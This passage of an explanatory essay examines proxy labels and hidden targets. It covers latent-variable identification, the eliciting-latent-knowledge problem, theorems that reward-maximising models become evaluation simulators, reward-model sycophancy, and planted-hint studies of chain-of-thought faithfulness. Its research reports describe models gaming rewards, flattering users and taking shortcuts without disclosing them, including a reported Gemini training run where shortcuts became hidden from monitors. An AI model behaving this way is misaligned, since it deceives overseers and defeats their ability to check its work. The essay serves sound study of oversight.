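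The example depends on the normal distribution, whose shape doesn't change under rotation. If the hidden variables weren't normal and their effects still simply added together, the analyst could usually tell the descriptions apart. But if the effects can take any form, the analyst again can't tell them apart. One can transform each hidden variable to make it normal, rotate the pair as before, and then transform the results back to the original distributions. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the originals, but each is a mixture of need and access.

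### What restores identification

An intervention can exclude the wrong description. Suppose new clinics open in some districts, raising the variance of access from 1 to 4 without affecting need. Need and access are still independent, but $Z_1'$ and $Z_2'$ now have a correlation of −0.6. If the analyst knows that the clinics changed only one hidden variable and left it independent of the other, only the true description fits, though the order and signs of the variables remain undetermined.

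A second view of the same patients can also help recover need. A nurse's interview at home depends on need but not on access, so it correlates with the sum of spending and emergency visits, $2Z_1$, but not with their difference, $2Z_2$. Need is then whatever the interview and the record have in common. If the interview also depended on something else in the record, such as how readily people complain, the method would mix that into its estimate of need.

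Analysts can also recover the target by using side information. They may know that some recorded feature, such as age, affects need but not access, or they may have clinicians assess a few dozen patients, far fewer than a model would need to learn the whole task from assessments alone.

Differences between environments can play the role of interventions. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, use the example of drones from several manufacturers. The hidden variable is manufacturing quality, and the proxy is an expert's assessment, which is too crude to distinguish some levels of quality. They group the levels that the expert can't tell apart into classes. Their theorem gives conditions under which the data still determine the best prediction of a new manufacturer's drone performance:

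- Manufacturers differ only in how common each level of quality is. A given level has the same effect on the drones' design and performance, and on the expert's assessments, at every manufacturer.
- The expert's assessments differ enough between classes that no class's pattern is a weighted sum of the others.
- Among drones of the same design, the manufacturers in the data mix the classes in enough different ways.
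- The differences in performance between manufacturers follow from how they mix the classes.

A small example shows why the mixtures matter. Suppose there are two classes, and 80% of one manufacturer's drones and 30% of another's are in the better class. Drones of the same design fly for 26 minutes on average at the first manufacturer and 16 at the second. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average flight times in the two classes, then

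$$0.8g_1 + 0.2g_2 = 26, \qquad 0.3g_1 + 0.7g_2 = 16$$

so $g_1$ is 30 minutes and $g_2$ is 10. For a new manufacturer with half its drones in each class, the prediction is 20 minutes. If both of the original manufacturers had the same mixture, the equations would repeat each other and $g_1$ and $g_2$ would remain unknown.

Rahiminasab and colleagues report lower errors than earlier methods on images of simple shapes, records from an infant health programme and American census data. They simulated part of the data in these tests. The theorem also assumes that someone has measured the drones' performance. It applies when a hidden factor influences an observed outcome, so if the outcome in the data were next year's bill, it would give a robust prediction of bills.

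*Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) draws a related distinction. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether weekly calls to patients reduce admissions, and patients' unobserved need affects both who gets calls and who is admitted. One family of methods can estimate the effect of the calls from two suitable proxies of need without recovering need. The other uses Kruskal's theorem to recover the whole distribution, including need, except for the names of its categories, so only this second family would help a model that has to answer questions about need.

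The first family requires *completeness*, roughly meaning that the proxies reflect every relevant difference in the hidden variable. Guo and colleagues note that this is generally impossible to verify. Automating the choice of proxies doesn't avoid the problem. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, train neural networks to extract suitable proxies from a patient's data. Their method reduced the error in estimated treatment effects for new cases by 18.6% on a standard benchmark, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their training objectives whether the proxies are valid, because the confounder is unobserved.

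### Naming the recovered variable

Suppose a method succeeds and gives the hospital two numbers for each patient, one for need and one for access. The columns come without names and in no particular order. They also have no natural units. Doubling the need column and halving its effect on spending leaves every prediction unchanged:

$$X_1 = Z_1 + Z_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2Z_1) + Z_2$$

Reversing the sign of the hidden column and the sign of its effect leaves the model's fit to the proxies unchanged. If the effects can take any form, the analyst can also stretch the column unevenly without changing the fit. The scores therefore rank patients once someone has decided which end is high, but the analyst can't tell from them whether a patient with a score of 2 needs twice as much care as one with a score of 1, or where to set the cut-off for weekly calls.

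People need knowledge from outside the method to name the columns. They might check which column correlates with chronic illness and which with distance from a clinic, as Cronbach and Meehl would have recommended. Or they might have clinicians assess some patients, which would also supply a scale. In that case the method reduces the number of assessments needed, but some are still required.

The target may be a combination of several hidden causes. Suppose the hidden causes of the record are how ill patients are and how much help they get from family. One patient scores 3 for illness and 2 for help, and another scores 2 and 0.5. If need is illness minus help, the second patient has more need, by 1.5 to 1. If illness counts double, the first has more, by 4 to 3.5. Even if the method recovered both scores perfectly, the hospital would still have to decide how much each should count.

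## Whether the overseer's judgement is a legitimate proxy

When a question has no answer key, developers usually rely on someone's judgement. A clinician might approve some of a model's estimates of need and reject others, and training then makes the approved kind more common. Like medical bills, the clinician's verdict is a proxy label, so the model learns to predict the label rather than the need itself. Unlike bills, the verdict can also depend on how the model words its estimate, because the overseer reads the answer before judging it. Training can therefore reward any wording that sways the overseer.

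Suppose an overseer is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The overseer will approve 90 answers from a model that always gives the true answer, and all 100 from a model that gives the answer it predicts the overseer will judge correct.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to video that people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

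To predict the video correctly in such a case, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report information like this when its overseers can't check it. The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on simple scenes where people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

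- The *direct translator* converts the prediction model's internal representation of the vault into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple scenes, so they get identical training scores. After a theft that leaves no trace on the video, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the scenes make predictable mistakes, the human simulator gets the better score because it reproduces their mistakes.

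### Two theorems about honest answers

The missing diamond is hidden only from the overseer. Sunshine in the weather example is hidden from the model too, so the model can at best guess. Friedl and colleagues cover both situations by defining an honest answer as the model's own best guess. If $T$ is the target, $x$ is the model's input and $P_M$ stands for the model's own probabilities, the answer $a$ is honest when

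$$P_M(T = a \mid x) \ge P_M(T = t \mid x) \quad \text{for every } t$$

An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time still makes an honest call when they are wrong.

If developers could reward true answers, a capable model would do best by being honest, since its best guess is the answer most likely to earn the reward. But when the target is hidden, they can only reward agreement with the overseer's verdict $V$. An *evaluation simulator* is a model that answers what its overseer would believe. (The human simulator is the special case in which the overseer is a person.)

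The first theorem concerns *learnable mistakes*. An overseer makes one when, for some input in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

$$\arg\max_v P(V = v \mid x) \ne \arg\max_t P(T = t \mid x)$$

Suppose reward is highest when a model's answer matches the overseer's verdict, and for some training input the most probable verdict differs from the model's best guess about the target. Then every *robustly capable* model, meaning one that earns the most reward possible in all the training conditions, is an evaluation simulator, because it maximizes reward on that input by giving the most probable verdict instead of its best guess.

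The second theorem supposes that the overseer makes no such mistakes in training but does make them in some other conditions. Rewarding the best guess and rewarding agreement with the overseer then favour the same behaviour throughout training. Training may produce either an honest model or an evaluation simulator, and the two give different answers only once conditions change.

### Sunshine on a warm, dry day

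Suppose an overseer calls every warm, dry day sunny. The model has learned from climate records that coastal stations often have high cloud on such days, so it puts the chance of sunshine at 40% when it reads a warm, dry report from the coast. Nobody measured sunshine there. The honest answer is "not sunny", and the simulated answer is "sunny". If the model's 40% is right, 100 such reports turn out as follows:

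| Answer | Times rewarded | Times true |
|---|---|---|
| "Not sunny" (honest) | 0 | 60 |
| "Sunny" (simulated) | 100 | 40 |

The overseer here has the same report as the model but reasons from a false belief about the weather. The main formulation in Friedl and colleagues assumes that the overseer has a correct picture of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic in a footnote. The argument for the first theorem still works, because it doesn't depend on where the mistakes come from.

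Asking for a probability wouldn't help. Some scoring rules reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities, but only when forecasts are scored against the actual outcome. If developers score them against the overseer's verdict, which is always "sunny", a forecast of a 100% chance of sun gets the best score.

Random mistakes do less harm. Suppose the overseer called 45% of these days sunny, with no pattern the model could detect. The overseer's most likely verdict would then be "not sunny", and the honest answer would be rewarded on 55% of the days, compared with 45% for the simulated answer.

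The second theorem applies if all the training reports come from an inland region where 90% of warm, dry days are sunny. An honest model and an evaluation simulator both answer "sunny" there and receive every reward. The sky is overcast on the other 10% of those days, so the feedback is perfect only in the sense that the overseer's verdict always matches the best guess from the report. When the developers deploy the model on the coast, only the honest model changes its answer. A test there with the same overseer would favour the simulator, much as the colour-guided annotator favoured colour in the altered digit example.

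### What the theorems assume

The first theorem applies only to models that earn all the available reward. Real models earn less, and a model that hasn't learned an overseer's habits can't exploit them. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the answer affects only the reward, and that the model and the overseer describe the world with the same variables. The second assumption is doubtful for a target as vague as need.

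The second theorem also requires that the feedback depend only on the model's behaviour and that the training method be *indifferent* between equally capable models, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because nothing in training separates the honest model from the simulator. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely a simulator is.

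Much therefore depends on whether real training favours either honest answers or imitation of the overseer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels corrected some of the labels' errors. If answering honestly is simpler than imitating one fallible judge, training may favour honesty. But Christiano and colleagues argue that if a model represents the world in terms very unlike human concepts, translating them may be more complicated than imitating how a person reasons, so training may favour imitation. Neither argument settles which of the two training favours for all questions.

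### Cues that reward models learn from ratings

Developers rarely have people judge every answer. They usually train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well with it. The language model can then exploit any cue the reward model picked up from those comparisons. In the 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, a language model learned to repeat a planted phrase of agreement.

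In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They kept only questions that a reward model already got right, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Endorses user's wrong answer | Endorses user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
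| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The oldest model endorsed the user's suggestions about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The others endorsed wrong suggestions less often than right ones, but even the best endorsed nearly a quarter of the wrong ones.

Length also affects judgements, though no longer always in the same direction. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems with short and padded versions of correct answers. The older model favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

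All five models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. This bias is especially a problem when the target is hidden, because a hedged answer is then often the most honest one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training magnifies a small preference of this kind. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is undue agreement with the user.) In the idealised case, training turns the original model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, into

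$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the user. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ it agrees 83% of the time.

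To see how often rewards favour agreement, they took many prompts that contained a user's mistake and, for each one, compared the rewards of 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-reward answer from several made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

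Human raters may be less to blame than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, but it reached 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 10.6 in HH-RLHF. It was often largest where the user was right.

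For invalid moral claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in their own chats, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is some evidence for Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward their own misconceptions when they rate answers to their own questions, although the collections differ in many other ways. A language model classified the claims as invalid, so the finding also relies on an overseer. The model's verdicts matched the majority of human judges on 92% of a sample of 299 answers.

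Replacing human raters with a model that follows written principles doesn't necessarily stop sycophancy from being rewarded. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of a Gemma model guided by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### When the overseer is a good guide

An overseer's verdict can still be evidence. In the sunshine example, the verdict gives the model no new information because the overseer works it out from the report alone. But if an overseer who has looked out of the window and is right 90% of the time calls the day sunny, the chance of sunshine rises from 40% to 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 86%. The honest answer is then "sunny", and the model is entitled to rely on the verdict as a cue.

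Overseers can also improve. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary preferences don't count as errors. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong, and rechecking the few judgements that most influence what the model learns. If a critic pointed out the high cloud on the coast, the weather overseer could decline to judge those reports. This works as long as enough questions remain on which the overseer is confident and right.

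Sometimes a person's judgement is itself the target, as when someone asks which of two poems they will prefer. A model that predicts their preference is answering the question they asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accordingly don't count respecting a genuine preference as sycophancy. But a model trained on other people's ratings may predict those people's preferences rather than the user's.

A patient's need for care depends partly on a value judgement and partly on facts. A hospital can reasonably let its clinicians decide how much a lack of family help should count compared with illness, but whether a patient's kidneys are failing doesn't depend on what any clinician thinks. A model that predicts the clinicians' verdicts may therefore get the weighting right and still repeat their mistakes about the illness.

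### Proposed remedies

One approach is to train on scenes that would fool an ordinary overseer. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the scene, since that person knows what happened. But a reporter that checks for every trick a human could think of would also pass this training, and it would miss tricks that no human understands. AI assistance helps humans understand more tricks, but this kind of reporter would still miss any that they can't understand even with that help.

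The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 further proposals from a public contest, 32 of which won prizes. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. A reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among answers that fit the video. The centre rejects a method if it finds any plausible case where the method fails, so its counterexamples don't show that these methods would usually fail in practice.

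Other remedies target a single cue. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model agree more often. In the example with a one-point advantage, the penalty is one point, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false claim, so using it requires knowing which claims are false, and nobody knows that when the target is hidden.

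*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead separates causal from non-causal features inside the reward model, and reports lower sensitivity to sycophancy. Fein and colleagues reduced the preferences about length and hedging by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation. When they tried this with agreement, they couldn't reduce endorsement of wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less endorsement of right ones.

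Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter but more confident, and it got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Their paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another cue, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer, so developers have to examine the answers the model gives after training. None of the 30 published works on such remedies that the paper reviews reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone.

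Another option is to write explicit criteria before judging. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model do this for each question before it scores the answers, so that a list of bullet points doesn't pass for a thorough essay. This should help when the judge knows what a good answer requires but gets distracted. It wouldn't help the weather overseer, who might well write down "warm and dry" as the criteria for sunshine.

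Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, uses flawed feedback but includes a description of the evaluator in each training example to show the model how the feedback is flawed. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator to the model and hope it adapts its answers accordingly.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint, and then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of tests, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, though it refused more often, so the method recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost when training on the biased articles without labels.

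In the other experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the label gave. When the label described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The effect did not appear in three of the nine training runs.

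The addition test is easier than the problem of hidden targets in one respect, because the model had already seen evaluators who rewarded the right behaviour. Honesty earned more reward whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, so the model only had to extrapolate to a stricter evaluator. In the sunshine example, no overseer in training rewards "not sunny" on a warm, dry day. Developers could label the training feedback as coming from someone who hasn't seen the sky, and later ask for the answer that someone who has seen it would approve. A model that simulated this second overseer would give its best guess about the sun, which is the honest answer. But no training example shows whether the model would interpret the new label that way.

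The theorems don't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. That requires a reliable way to identify the model's best guess from those workings. Where measurement is possible, the developers could take a more direct approach by putting sunshine recorders at some coastal stations and rewarding agreement with them. The simulated answer would then lose reward at those stations. A model could still be honest there and simulate the overseer elsewhere, so the developers should choose the stations at random and make sure nothing in a report reveals which ones have a recorder.

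## How to judge the cues in a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer who can't check an answer can at least read how the model says it got there. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It raises three separate questions about any cue. The answer *depends* on the cue if changing the cue would change the answer. The model *discloses* the cue if its reasoning gives the cue as a reason. The cue is *legitimate* if the model is entitled to rely on it. The hospital model could combine these in several ways:

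| Depends on the cue | Discloses it | Legitimate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kidney disease raises the estimate of need, and the reasoning cites it |
| Yes | No | Yes | A high blood pressure reading raises the estimate, but the reasoning cites only the kidney disease |
| Yes | Yes | No | The X-ray marker raises the estimate, and the reasoning explains that this hospital's patients are usually sicker |
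| Yes | No | No | The marker raises the estimate, but the reasoning cites only the kidney disease |
| No | Yes | Yes | The reasoning cites kidney disease, but the estimate would have been the same without it |

A model can also ignore a legitimate cue, which breaks the principle of total evidence. If the reasoning mentions only kidney disease, an overseer can't tell from reading it whether the marker had any influence, and has to change the input to find out.

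### Experiments with planted hints

The usual method is to add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts where the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

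In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them under 2% of the time.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened 10,276 times. Some of those changes may have been chance, since a model that gives two options similar probabilities can switch between them without any hint.

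Young then asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning relied on it to reach the answer and didn't merely mention it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged this for five of the hints. (The sixth only reordered the options, so there was no text to acknowledge.) A second method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two methods gave quite different rates of disclosure:

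| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question contains the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the cue was a professor's opinion, nearly all the reasoning counted as disclosure under the looser method, but Claude found that only about half of it relied on that opinion. A model might write that a professor favours B, say it will work the problem out itself, and then arrive at B. An overseer who searched for the word "professor" would count that as disclosure, although the reasoning presents the answer as the model's own work.

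A disclosure rate depends as much on the hints and the judge as on the model. The models disclosed influential hints 69.7% of the time by Claude's judgement and 82.6% by the other method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young says the ranking of the models was stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated since that study, and the judge may have been more lenient.

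An overseer who reads only a model's final answers can also miss hints that the model acknowledged in its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Barez and colleagues set out four requirements. Each step has to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion has to depend on the stated steps rather than a hidden factor, the reasoning has to include every critical factor, and the steps should be sound. They object when a model describes a method it didn't use, though they don't expect it to write down every internal computation. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described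 adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers who traced its internal workings found that it had partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be accurate but incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to omit most of what happened inside the model. In their hint experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning in every setting failed the usual test of disclosure. They then looked for signs that this reasoning still mattered.

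One check sampled many answers to the same question to see whether any disclosed the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples disclosed it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With less conspicuous hints, extra samples hardly helped. An overseer normally reads only one answer, where disclosure can be much less likely. If the rate were the same for every question, a model that disclosed the hint only 13% of the time would reach about 90% over 16 samples, because $1 - 0.87^{16}$ is about 0.89.

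Their other main check divides a hint's effect into two parts. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question and the reasoning when there is a hint. If $p_h$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = E[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the hint is left out but the old reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 30% with only the hint and 40% with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect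 is 30. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the model's answer and isn't just added after the model has decided. It is less reassuring for an overseer, because if a hint leads a model to write persuasive arguments for B, and those arguments lead it to answer B, the overseer sees the arguments but can't tell where they came from.

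Editing the reasoning can show whether a model uses the steps it writes. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did this with small models they trained on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write 18 − 19 and then 96. If someone changes the middle step to 20 − 19, a model that follows its steps will answer 1, while a model that skips them will still answer 96. The models learned to follow their steps only when the steps in the training data contained few errors, and when errors were common they learned to ignore the steps and calculate from the original question.

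### Decisions without an answer key

The hint experiments use questions with known answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models depend on a cue and disclose it in decisions that have no answer key. Seven models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. Another language model proposed cues that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one cue.

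Suppose a model approves 150 of 2,500 loan applications only in the version that mentions a minority religion, and 58 only in the version that mentions a majority religion. If the changes were random, the split would be close to even, so a gap this large shows that the model depends on religion. The test doesn't require knowing which applicants would have repaid, because it compares the model's decisions only with each other. It can miss a cue that helps some applicants and hurts as many others.

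The researchers tested disclosure on the pairs in which the decision changed. They called a cue undisclosed if the reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other.

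One cue related to race appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's admissions responses sometimes included the argument that an applicant "adds diversity value", while its loan responses described the applicant's background as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that Grok may still be biased even when its responses mention the cue.

The paper leaves open which cues are legitimate, and some of its findings show how hard that would be to decide. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. Formal writing might be a sign of a careful borrower, or it might only reflect where someone went to school. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it has no data on who repaid.

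These methods also find only the cues that a person or a model selects for testing. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave 200 people various explanations of an image model's decisions, such as maps of the pixels that mattered most. None of the explanations helped participants detect a model's reliance on a misleading signal if they hadn't been told what to look for. For those who had been told, only one kind of explanation helped, and only when the signal was visible.

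### What removing a cue can show

Some researchers define a bad cue by what happens when it is gone. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reasoning counts as a *shortcut* if the answer passes the evaluation only while a hint or loophole is present and fails once someone removes it. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- They told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was the correct one.
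- They trained a model on maths problems where the question number was always the answer.
- They trained a model with a faulty checker that accepted any answer divisible by 5.

Models that took shortcuts tended to settle on an answer early and then write the rest of the reasoning around it. Zhang and colleagues detect this by interrupting the model after each step and measuring how strongly it already favours particular answers. For one small model given the professor hint, their method ranked a random shortcut above a random piece of faithful reasoning 78% of the time on maths problems, but only 64% of the time on code problems. The method did better than asking GPT-4o to read the reasoning, especially on code problems where the solution was hidden in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed shortcuts and false alarms lower the score, it scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.38.

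The definition works for these cases because the researchers already knew which cues were illegitimate, but it would give absurd results as a general rule. If a patient's only sign of danger is a very high blood pressure reading, a model will identify the patient's need when the reading is in the record and miss it when the reading is removed, because the reading is essential evidence. Removing a sound measurement changes the answer just as removing a misleading one does, so a changed answer means only that the model relied on the measurement. Settling on an answer early isn't necessarily a fault either, since a doctor who sees a broken bone on an X-ray needn't deliberate for long.

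Even the professor hint isn't clearly illegitimate. Suppose a model thinks that option A has a 55% chance of being right and that B, C and D have 15% each. It then learns that a professor who is right on 80% of such questions favours B. If the professor's mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, the probability of B becomes

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.067} \approx 68\%$$

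The model should switch to B. In Young's experiment the professor was always wrong, but the models could not have known that. A model that switched and said so arguably did nothing wrong, unless the question was meant to test what it could work out without help.

Removing a cue can also fail to show that it matters. If the X-ray marker and the postcode both reveal which hospital a patient uses, deleting either one may leave the estimate unchanged, because the model can get the same information from the other. An auditor who tested them one at a time would then wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

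Cues are even harder to judge when the target is hidden. Zhang and colleagues need a checker to establish that an answer becomes wrong without the hint, but when nobody knows the right answer, an auditor can see only that the model's answer changes.

### When Google penalised the reasoning by accident

Training a model not to write about bad cues in its reasoning can make its use of them harder for overseers to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by mistake, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

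*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to such shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have increased from 112 to about 459, while open ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801.

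A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that it had stopped mentioning them because of the penalty. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but leaving out a sentence is usually easier than solving the problem properly, and both avoid the penalty. The resulting model resembles an evaluation simulator, except that it adapts its reasoning to the overseer as well as its answer.

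### Whether disclosure makes a doubtful cue acceptable

The best argument for disclosing a cue is that readers can then allow for it. Suppose a patient starts with even odds of high need, illnesses triple the odds and postcode doubles them. The model correctly reports odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. A nurse who knows the patient comes from a poor district, and thinks the model used only illnesses, may double the odds again, to 92%. If the model had disclosed that it used the postcode, she would have left the estimate alone. If she also knew the district's health had improved since the model's training, she could have removed the postcode's effect.

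Disclosure also lets people challenge a cue. A loan applicant who learns that informal writing counted against her can rewrite the application or complain to the lender. If developers treat every admission of a doubtful cue as a failure, they may get silence instead, as Google did. That is a good reason not to punish disclosure, but disclosing a cue doesn't make it acceptable.

The opposing argument is that disclosing a cue doesn't change its effects. An applicant whom a bank rejects for her religion has the same complaint whether or not the model's reasoning mentions it, and she may never see that reasoning. Readers may also fail to correct for the cue. A loan officer who handles hundreds of applications a day will probably accept most of the model's recommendations. Disclosure can also be falsely reassuring, as when the reasoning calls an applicant's background irrelevant but the model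 gives it weight anyway. Zaman and Srivastava raise the related concern that developers may train models to mention the kinds of hints researchers plant in tests, without getting them to disclose more of the factors that matter in real decisions.

Which side is right depends on the objection to the cue. A well-informed reader can correct for the possibility that postcode no longer predicts need, or that spending reflects access to care, so disclosure removes much of the problem. But if the objection is that using religion is unfair, the reader can only correct the decision itself, and disclosure is evidence against the model.

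### An essay with a claim nobody can check

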